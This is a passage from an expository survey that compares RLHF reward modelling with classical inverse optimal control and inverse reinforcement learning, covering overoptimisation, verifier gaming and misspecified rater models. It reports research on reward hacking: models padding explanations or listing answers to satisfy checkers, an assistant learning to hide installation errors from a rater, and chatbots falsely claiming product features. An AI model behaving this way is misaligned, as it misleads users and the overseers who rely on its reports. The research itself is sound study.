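Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They tested a simpler alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without considering the other response, and uses the classifier's score as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, the classifier generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and its performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley–Terry did better when less than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

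The experiment has two limitations. The simulated raters made errors according to the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes, so the runs don't show how well either method works when raters depart from that curve. Sun and colleagues also judged each reward model by generating 500 responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, while the penalised optimum also depends on the size of the gaps between them. If the true gap in the earlier example is 1 and a reward model estimates it as 3, the order is still right, but with β = 0.5 the trained model gives response A 99% of the time instead of 65%.

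*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps a notion of quality but makes it less rigid. It starts from a more general probabilistic model of reward and shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case.

A more radical option is to give up the single reward. Suppose raters see three responses and their choices form a cycle:

- A beats B 90% of the time.
- B beats C 60% of the time.
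- C beats A 60% of the time.

No set of rewards can reproduce this, since r_A would have to be above r_B, r_B above r_C, and r_C above r_A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first because of its large win over B. It predicts that A beats C about 60% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

Methods such as Nash learning from human feedback use the win rates directly. They treat training as a game between two policies and look for one that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy outputs C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each, even though Bradley–Terry ranks A first. Liu and colleagues describe a related family of methods, from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, that maximise some increasing function of the win rate against the reference model, minus the usual penalty. If that function is the log-odds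 and Bradley–Terry holds, these methods have the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

These methods make weaker assumptions about raters, but they also recover less. When preferences form a cycle, how good a response is depends on which responses it is compared with, so there is no underlying score to find. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants a model that people prefer, but not to someone who wants to know what the raters value.

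### The rater judges and the model acts

Rust's study inferred Zurcher's objective from his own behaviour, whereas RLHF infers the raters' objective and uses it to shape a language model's behaviour. Rawat concludes that RLHF is not an inverse problem in the IRL sense, because its purpose is to train a model and not to explain anyone's behaviour. That describes the purpose fairly, but the reward-model step still infers an objective from choices, so it can go wrong in the same ways as Rust's inference.

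Because the rater is separate from the actor and doesn't have to plan, developers can interpret a pick without knowing the rater's discount factor or solving Bellman's equation. Christiano and colleagues still had to consider time within each clip. Their formula simply adds up the rewards, which they note could mean that the rater doesn't care when things happen during the clip.

Raters don't have to live with what they choose. A commuter who picks the train has to ride it, but InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's questions, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might misread what the user had wanted. The contractors were also following instructions. OpenAI asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Their choices therefore reflect their instructions as well as their own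 values, and the same people could have produced a different reward model under different instructions.

The table compares the standard pipeline with the classical assumptions. "Openly" means the assumption appears in the stated method, and "silently" means the method depends on the assumption without modelling it.

| Classical assumption | In RLHF | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The observer knows the dynamics | Dropped | The episode ends after one response |
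| The agent's beliefs are correct | Kept silently | A pick based on a false belief counts as a preference |
| The objective has a known, simple formula | Dropped | A neural network takes its place |
| A single number measures how good an outcome is | Kept openly | The reward model outputs one score |
| The agent optimises, with noise of a known kind | Kept openly | Bradley–Terry specifies the noise |
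| The observer sees what the agent sees | Kept silently | The reward model gets only the text, while raters may know more |
| There is one agent with one unchanging objective | Kept silently | One reward model fits everyone's picks |
| Observation doesn't change behaviour | Kept silently | Raters know that developers will use their picks |
| The objective and the behaviour belong to the same agent | Dropped | Raters judge, and the language model acts |

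## What replaced the quadratic cost?

In RLHF, a reward model replaces the quadratic cost. Kalman's cost for a one-variable plant had two weights, while a reward model may have billions of parameters, and nobody can write down a formula for what it measures. The quadratic form was restrictive, but developers lost several advantages by giving it up.

### What the quadratic form provided

In a linear plant, averaging two control plans also averages the movements they produce, and a quadratic penalty on the average is never higher than the average of the two penalties. This makes the forward problem convex, so a search can't get stuck on a plan that is only locally best. If control carries a positive penalty, only one plan is best. The inverse problem has few unknowns, since Q contains only six independent weights when there are three state variables. The theory could also fail, as it did for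 the gain of 1.5.

Errors in the weights also did little harm. Take the plant x' = x + u again, with true weights q = 3 and r = 1. Under the law u = −kx, the deviation shrinks as e^(−(k−1)t), so the total cost from x = 1 is

(3 + k²) / (2(k − 1))

The best gain is 3, which gives a cost of 3. An observer who wrongly infers q = 8 picks a gain of 4, which raises the cost by only about 6%, to 19/6.

| Inferred q | Gain chosen | True cost from x = 1 | Increase |
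|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.50 | 17% |
| 3 (correct) | 3 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | 3.17 | 6% |
| 24 | 6 | 3.90 | 30% |
| 99 | 11 | 6.20 | 107% |

The observer has to overestimate q by a factor of about 30 to double the cost. Small errors add little cost because the cost curve is flat near its lowest point. Even with a large error, the controller still brings x back to zero, because any q of zero or more leads to a gain of at least 2. No such estimate rewards a large deviation. These results depend on the true cost being quadratic, with only its weights unknown.

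### From chosen features to learned ones

Abbeel and Ng took a first step away from the quadratic cost by using a weighted sum of features. The quadratic cost is the special case in which the features are squares and products of the state variables. Designers could now include any measurable feature, but they still had to know which ones mattered. In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum in Ziebart's entropy method with a neural network. A year later, Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* extended neural costs to continuous movements by sampling movements instead of considering every possible one, as earlier methods had to.

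In a reward model for text, the features are whatever the underlying language model learned from its training text. The largest reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) has 72 billion parameters.

Hand-picked features have since returned as rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward built from a list of written criteria for each prompt, such as a fact that a medical answer should mention. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. This is Abbeel and Ng's formula with the criteria as features, except that the weights come with the rubric instead of being inferred from behaviour.

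All these rewards still reduce an outcome to a single number, so if that number is a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a false statement. NVIDIA limited such trade-offs for instructions that a program can check. A response that breaks any of these instructions scores zero regardless of quality, and one that follows them all scores 1 plus a bonus for quality.

When behaviour extends over time, the reward is usually also a sum over steps. Google Maps adds up the rewards of the road segments on a route, so it can't represent a driver who would accept one unpaved stretch but not two. A reward model that scores a whole response avoids this assumption within the response, but training that adds up scores over a conversation makes the assumption again.

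### Optimisation finds the errors

A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, so its scores for responses very different from those are extrapolations. Training another model to maximize the scores then favors overrated responses as well as good ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts with a simple case in which the score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain in the score is real. Under these assumptions the true reward rises less than the score but never falls. If it does fall, the errors must be worse than the simple case assumes, for example because they are especially large for unusual responses.

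Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements for their experiment than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy to see whether the gold reward would fall. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

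The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α measures the early gain, and β measures how fast errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, the gain returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

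Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalizing divergence from the reference model worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Skipping the reward model, as DPO does, doesn't help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

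### More data and larger reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others, so the most a model can do is find the best of the 2M. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). The divergence K from the reference model sets a second limit, which gives

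gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by less than 40%.

Aouad and colleagues ran experiments using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The highest gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), and this curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation. But they selected among existing responses and did not train a language model. They also located each peak by consulting the gold model, and a developer whose gold standard is human judgement can't check as easily when to stop.

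In actual training, larger reward models have helped. NVIDIA's team trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against reward models of several sizes, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results on a helpfulness test that corrects for style. With the smallest, which had 7 billion, the language model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. The team also had to change how it averaged the training loss and put bounds on the scores to extend stable training with this reward model from 350 steps to 950. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model needed neither change, nor a KL penalty, in a run of several hundred steps.

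Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit in creative writing. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. When the reward model grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters, the peak rating of the 4-billion-parameter writing model it trained rose from 1488 to 1719 on a chess-style scale, so a reward model can usefully be larger than the model it trains.

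Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to choosing a judge. One judge that reasoned before its verdict agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time partway through training and 82.3% at the end, but the earlier version trained a better writer. The gold judge was also a language model, and its ratings may have been exploitable too. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated writer began with the same line.

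### Ensembles

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how far this can go. Suppose J reward models each have errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ². High correlations are likely in practice. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models reduce overoptimisation, but points out that developers often build all the members from the same base model, which can give them the same errors.

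Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were that much better. This is another failure of identification, and only outside evidence about quality can resolve it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that averaged the verdicts of four language models on solutions to school maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, but then fell while the average verdict kept rising.

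### Rewards checked by a program

A program that checks answers avoids the inverse problem only if the developer wants nothing more than a correct answer, which is often not the case. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles that asked for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained on program-checked rewards, including GPT-5, instead listed the answer for each train, which satisfied the checker. Models without that training, such as GPT-4o, did not do this, though other differences between the models might contribute.

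Researchers disagree about how much a flawed checker matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training tolerates error rates of up to 20%, and any cheating comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies small flaws.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) offers evidence that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Its models explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute exactly which features of each one mattered. Training for 150 steps with a reward based on this exact computation raised the true score on unfamiliar rules from 0.731 to 0.871.

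A flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing irrelevant ones carried no penalty. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Random errors in another checker mostly slowed learning, and errors that left the ranking of explanations unchanged did no harm. The model learned almost nothing from a checker that scored only the decision to allow or block, because it already got that right. These models had only 4 billion parameters, and the damage varied between runs, but the padding recurred.

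### Why not go back to a simple form?

The case for flexible rewards is that nobody knows a simple formula for what people value, and optimisation exploits whatever a simple formula leaves out. For example, NVIDIA's team noticed that a rule that checks whether a summary is under 300 words gives full marks to a bad summary under that limit.

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics were more detailed but had a similar problem. When a weak language model did the checking, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, language models that judged the responses without the rubric preferred those from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Errors in the quadratic cost were tolerable because its form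 was right, but a short list of criteria doesn't have that protection.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives some of the best evidence that a more flexible reward can help. Barnes and colleagues compared several forms of reward in nine metropolitan areas, inferring each with the same method. Hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of driving routes exactly.

| Form of the reward | Parameters in the worldwide version | Driving routes matched exactly |
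|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate reward for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate rewards | about 360 million | 50.3% |

The neural network alone added less than one percentage point, so a weighted sum of the recorded features describes drivers' preferences nearly as well. Most of the improvement came from giving each segment its own reward, which can capture anything the features miss. That includes roads that drivers like or avoid for unrecorded reasons, and errors in the map, such as the open gate in Nottingham. The comparison is good evidence that the designers' list of features was incomplete, and weaker evidence that drivers' preferences have a complicated form.

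The setting also protects a flexible reward from the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues found. A route planner can choose only among roads on the map, and the test trips came from the same two-week period as the training trips. Barnes and colleagues also kept the total reward of each segment at or below zero, so the planner could never gain by driving in circles. A language model isn't limited to a fixed set of responses, and training can push it towards text unlike anything its raters compared.

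## Are the dynamics still known, and to whom?

In Google Maps, both the planner and the driver know where a left turn leads. Classical work usually treated the observer's and the agent's knowledge of the dynamics as the same. Kalman used the same plant equations for the person designing the control law and the person analysing it afterwards. Rust estimated how far buses travel and assumed that Zurcher expected the same. But either the observer or the agent can be wrong about the dynamics while the other is right.

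### A wrong model of the plant

Take the plant x' = ax + u again, with r = 1 and a gain of 3. The implied weight on squared deviation is q = 9 − 6a. The true value of a is 1, so the correct weight is q = 3.

An observer who believes that a = 0 thinks a deviation would stay the same size without control. The strong correction then seems to reflect a high penalty on deviation, and the observer infers a weight of 9. An observer who believes that a = 1.5 infers a weight of 0, as if the controller only had to keep the plant stable. An observer who believes that a = 2 gets −3 from the formula and concludes that the law is not optimal for any cost of Kalman's form.

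These errors stay hidden as long as the observer keeps using the same wrong equation. An observer who believes that a = 0 and infers q = 9 calculates an optimal gain of 3, exactly as observed. The mistake matters once the observer combines the inferred weight with different dynamics. If the observer learns that a = 1 and redesigns the controller with q = 9, the new gain is about 4.2, which raises the true cost by 7%.

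Now suppose the observer is right about the plant and the designer was wrong. The designer's true weight is 3, and a designer who believes that a equals â chooses the gain â + √(â² + 3).

| Designer's belief about a | Gain chosen | Weight inferred by an observer who uses a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.79 | 6.79 |
| 2 | 4.65 | 12.29 |

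All five designers have the same objective. The error in the inferred weight is 2k(â − a), where â is the designer's value and a is the observer's, so it does not depend on the plant's actual behaviour. An observer who shared the designer's mistake would infer the weight correctly. To recover an objective from a known policy, the observer needs to know what the agent believes about the dynamics, while the true dynamics matter for predicting what will happen next.

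Some researchers have tried to make IRL less sensitive to wrongly assumed dynamics. Skalse and Abate cite an algorithm that Viano and colleagues designed for this purpose in 2021.

### The ant with two disabled legs

An observer can also mix the dynamics into the reward without writing them down. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows how this happens in an experiment with a disabled four-legged robot, which it calls an ant.

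Their method trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from those of a learning agent, and rewards the agent for moves that the classifier classifies as the expert's. It needs no equations of motion because the simulator produces each next state. Once the agent matches the expert, the quantity inside the classifier equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is also the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). The advantage compares the value of an action with the value of the state. Used as a reward, it fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it keeps rewarding the leg movements that suited a healthy body even if the body changes and they no longer work.

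Fu and colleagues therefore split the quantity into a reward and a shaping term, and let the reward depend only on the state. They tested this in a maze where the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. The agent reached the goal consistently only when the reward depended on the state alone. When the reward also depended on the action, the agent kept taking the blocked path.

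After learning a reward for the ant, the researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs, then trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy scored 130, averaged over five runs, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied directly from the healthy ant had been nearly optimal before the change, but it scored −59 afterward and did not move the ant forward.

Two later papers repeated the test. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports about 176 for the state-only version of Fu's method and 46 for the version that includes actions. *f-IRL* (2020) reports being unable to reproduce the performance that Fu and colleagues had found. It is therefore clearer that the state-only version does better than how much better it does.

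Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a simulated half-cheetah whose body stayed the same, the state-only reward led to a score of 892, while the unrestricted one led to 1,840. A reward that ignores actions can't represent a dislike of effort, for example. Rawat and Rust write that, outside simulators, a self-driving car whose reward comes from city driving may fail on country roads if that reward reflects the habits of city traffic.

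### Text, tools and conversations

A language model that writes a single answer has very simple dynamics. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the current state with that token added. This step is deterministic and the same in every environment, so the dynamics don't need to be estimated.

The dynamics are no longer fully known when the model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns. The next state then includes text the model did not write, such as a command's output or the user's reply, and developers have no formula for its probabilities. They can run real commands, or have another model play the user, but training with a simulated user depends on how closely it resembles real ones.

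The agent's beliefs matter here too. If a model deletes a folder, it may have been indifferent to the files, or it may have treated an earlier message as evidence that a backup existed. Anyone inferring the model's objective from the deletion has to decide which explanation is right.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can read all of a text-only answer, but tools also let an agent do much of its work out of their sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when raters judge from incomplete evidence.

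Let G(s) be the true total reward for a course of events s. The rater sees only some observations o and gives each possible course of events a probability B(s|o). Lang and colleagues keep softmax choice, but the rater now compares expected rewards:

G_obs = Σ B(s|o) G(s)

Developers who assume that the rater saw everything will recover G_obs instead of G, so training will favour whatever looks good to the rater. If the events fully determine what the rater sees, developers will recover G_obs even with unlimited comparisons.

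In their main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, so that any failure produces an error message in the log, install it with errors redirected away from the log, or skip it. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one.

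An example with made-up numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and success is worth 10. A failure with a visible error is worth −6, a hidden failure is worth −8 because nobody knows to fix it, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. The rater thinks that 25% of silent logs hide a failure and the rest mean no attempt was made, and so values a silent log at −2.

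| Behaviour | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4 |
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −2 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors. Normal installation would look best only if the rater suspected a hidden failure behind more than 75% of silent logs. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the assistant switched behaviour exactly where they had calculated it would.

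They call this failure deceptive inflation. On average, the rater's overestimate is larger for the assistant's policy than for the truly best policy, which makes the assistant's policy look better. The definition concerns the effect on the rater, so it doesn't require intent to deceive.

The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up real value to make the rater underestimate it less. Suppose the assistant has to install NumPy, and the normal log is empty when the installation succeeds. A sceptical rater may suspect that the assistant did nothing. A long, detailed log would show that it did the work, so RLHF can favour that log even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

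Lang and colleagues prove that when observations are deterministic, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy the assistant followed and reasoned perfectly about the environment. Such a rater could give correct feedback without reading the log. This assumption is the rater's version of rational expectations, and they call it unrealistic.

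A more practical remedy is to include the rater's beliefs in the choice model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings. The corrected method found the best policy in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The corrected method failed in the fourth setting because of the CUDA problem. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's comparisons determine only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors fits the rater's choices as well as the true one. The corrected method also requires someone to know the rater's beliefs, which was easy here only because the raters were simulated.

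### Summed reward or regret?

Raters may also need to know the dynamics just to compare two clips. Christiano and colleagues' formula adds up the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead compare regret, meaning how much total reward the agent gave up during the clip compared with the best it could have done. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting,

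regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the value of acting optimally from a given state.

Suppose a robot is five steps from an exit and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will split evenly. The regret is 0 for the first clip. The second clip starts with V at −5 and ends seven steps from the exit, with V at −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first clip.

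*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar pair of clips, each with a summed reward of −2, and predicts that its human readers will prefer one. The 2022 paper found that regret fitted people's preferences better than summed reward did, and that the choice between the two affected how well the learned rewards performed. It left tests with deep learning to future work.

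When raters judge by regret, their preferences depend on their beliefs about the dynamics, because V depends on where each move could lead. A rater who wrongly believes there is another exit behind the robot will prefer the clip in which it walks away from the real one. If people judge by regret while developers assume they judge by summed reward, the developers will learn the advantage, the same quantity that tied the ant's reward to its old body, and mistake it for the reward.

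For single answers from a language model, comparing by regret is equivalent to comparing by reward. Nothing follows the answer, so its regret is V(x) − r(x,y), and V(x) cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard method for language models can be derived from either assumption. In a conversation, the two can differ, because a clarifying question may contain nothing useful in itself but leave the conversation in a much better position. The 2025 paper also explores influencing raters to judge in the way that developers assume, instead of changing the preference model.

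### Feedback after the consequences

A rater who has seen everything so far may still misjudge what will follow. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which courses to take. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is:

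- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 therefore gets 0.8. A customer who wants an 8K television but buys a 4K model because of the chatbot's false assurance gets −1, but may still rate the conversation highly.

Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, using a 70-billion-parameter language model to play the customers and raters. When the raters judged right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and utility rose, and utility ended above zero. This chatbot told a customer who asked for an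 8K television that none was available. Liang and colleagues also report that hindsight training improved both measures in a study with human participants.

They explain that immediate feedback depends on the rater's forecast, which the chatbot can influence by what it writes. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's account of the product, so a false account no longer helps. They argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. The argument is convincing about persuasion, but training could still favour recommendations whose results the simulator overrates. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than whether a course will prove useful ten years later.

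### Methods that never estimate the dynamics

Many recent IRL methods are "model-free", meaning that the observer uses recorded state transitions and avoids the difficult task of estimating p(s'|s,a). But Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations.

To explain a choice, the observer needs the value the agent expected from it. A model-free method calculates this value from what actually followed in the data. It therefore uses observed frequencies in place of the agent's beliefs, as Rust's study did with odometer readings.

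Suppose a reader of serial fiction continues after half of all episodes, and quitting is worth zero. Under softmax choice, continuing must also be worth zero to this reader. The recorded transitions show that later episodes have a value of 2, so the method assigns a reward of −2 to reading the next one. But if the reader expected later episodes to be worth nothing, the actual reward for reading the next one was zero. More records would make the estimate of −2 more precise without revealing the reader's pessimism.

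Rawat and Rust add that predicting behaviour under changed dynamics still requires a model of those dynamics. Estimating the reward without p therefore only postpones the need for a model if the reward will be used in a new environment.

### Inferring beliefs instead

If the objective is known, the observer can infer beliefs instead. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which Rawat and Rust describe, does this for professional tennis servers, who can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The study uses records of professional matches to estimate how often each kind of serve succeeds at each score, given the directions of the last two first serves.

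They then computed the best serving strategy against an opponent who doesn't adapt. It would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. Small advantages add up in tennis, where a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of service games. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy, because it is predictable and receivers would eventually learn it.

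To find out why the players fell short, Anderson and colleagues compared models in which the server plans for the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. For each model, they inferred the success rates that the server seemed to believe in. The model with planning for the current point usually fitted best, and the players' choices were then close to optimal given their inferred beliefs. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the main problem was mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, not an inability to optimise.

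Even here, the inferred beliefs depend on the choice model. If the server planned for the whole game, only more pessimistic beliefs would explain the same serves. The claim that professionals serve suboptimally also contradicts several earlier studies, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, which found about equal success rates for serves in different directions. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to their more powerful tests, which follow the whole service game instead of treating each point separately.

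In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer what a driver fails to notice. In their simplest test, a simulated car earns a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, it slips sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a bias against noticing ice plans a route as if some of the ice weren't there.

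Banerjee and colleagues then tried to explain this driver with ordinary IRL, which assumed full attention but allowed an extra reward for driving on ice. The best fit was noisier than the real driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also mostly avoided one of two icy patches that the driver had visited about equally often. This failure depends partly on the limited form of the extra reward. Cao and colleagues' result implies that a reward that could take any value for each position and action would reproduce how often the driver took each action in each position, so the inattention would look like a complicated preference for driving on ice.

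Banerjee and colleagues modelled attention directly and recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. They assumed that the reward was known, and they have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

Developers could do something similar with raters by including some questions whose answers a program can check and paying raters to get them right. Wrong answers would then point to mistaken beliefs or missed details. But this approach can't separate beliefs from values on questions where the right answer depends on what the raters want, which are the ones developers need a reward model for.

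## Do human raters choose rationally enough?

A rater who knows everything relevant may still choose badly. People skim, trust the answer that sounds more confident, and prefer the one that agrees with them. RLHF can tolerate some errors because the Bradley–Terry model allows for them. But the model assumes that the error rate follows a logistic curve as the difference in reward between two responses grows, and that raters always pick the better response more than half the time. If real errors don't fit these assumptions, the reward model will learn something other than what raters value.

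### What a wrong choice model can do

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this problem a precise form. An agent has a true reward R and behaves according to a choice model g, so the observer sees the policy g(R). The observer assumes a different choice model, f, and looks for a reward R′ that would produce the same policy:

f(R′) = g(R)

The observer has unlimited data. The assumed model tolerates the mismatch if every R′ that solves the equation is close enough to R. Skalse and Abate try two standards of closeness. The stricter one requires R′ to rank all policies in the same order as R, and the looser one requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

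| Assumed choice model | Tolerated under the strict standard | Tolerated under the looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | A wrong noise level | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy | No simple description |
| Exact optimality | Nothing | Nothing |

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless here because softmax probabilities depend only on Q/σ. An observer who assumes half the true σ infers values half as large, and halving every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The looser standard requires only that people choose the best action most often, so their choices need not follow softmax. A rater who usually prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one fails even that standard.

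None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even under the looser standard. Suppose the mouse in the T-shaped maze, which turns left 71% of the time, has a discount factor of 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90. The reward for each minute in chamber A is then multiplied by about 10.1 for the mouse but by 9 for the observer. The observer might infer a reward of 18.9 for turning left and −2 for each minute in A. This fits perfectly under the assumed discount factor, since 18.9 − 18 = 0.9, the log-odds of a left turn. Under the mouse's real discount factor, however, the same rewards make a left turn worth about 18.9 − 20.2 = −1.3, so a mouse with those rewards would turn left only 21% of the time.

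The error is so large because many rewards fit the behaviour, and they are interchangeable only if the discount factor is right. An observer who knew that the mouse cared only about being in A would make a minor error, inferring 0.100 per minute instead of 0.089. The problem arises in conversations and long tasks, but not in single answers to a prompt.

These results left open whether a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error in the reward as a distance between the true and inferred rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping, rescale what is left to length 1, and take half the length of the difference between the two. The distance is 0 when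 the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in exactly opposite order. If the discount factor or the dynamics are slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. At that distance, the two rescaled rewards point 60 degrees apart.

Small changes in the behaviour itself can distort the inferred reward even more. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous choice model, softmax included, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy may differ slightly from the model's prediction. Suppose a rater prefers A to B so weakly that softmax predicts they pick A 50.5% of the time, but a habit of clicking the right-hand response when in doubt lowers this to 49.5%. The inferred reward then favours B, the exact opposite of the rater's preference. Even without the habit, 50.5% would be two standard errors from an even split only after about 40,000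 comparisons.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance gives the same weight to reversing a preference of 0.02 as to reversing one of 20. A developer loses very little by getting a near-tie wrong.

### When a better model gives a better reward

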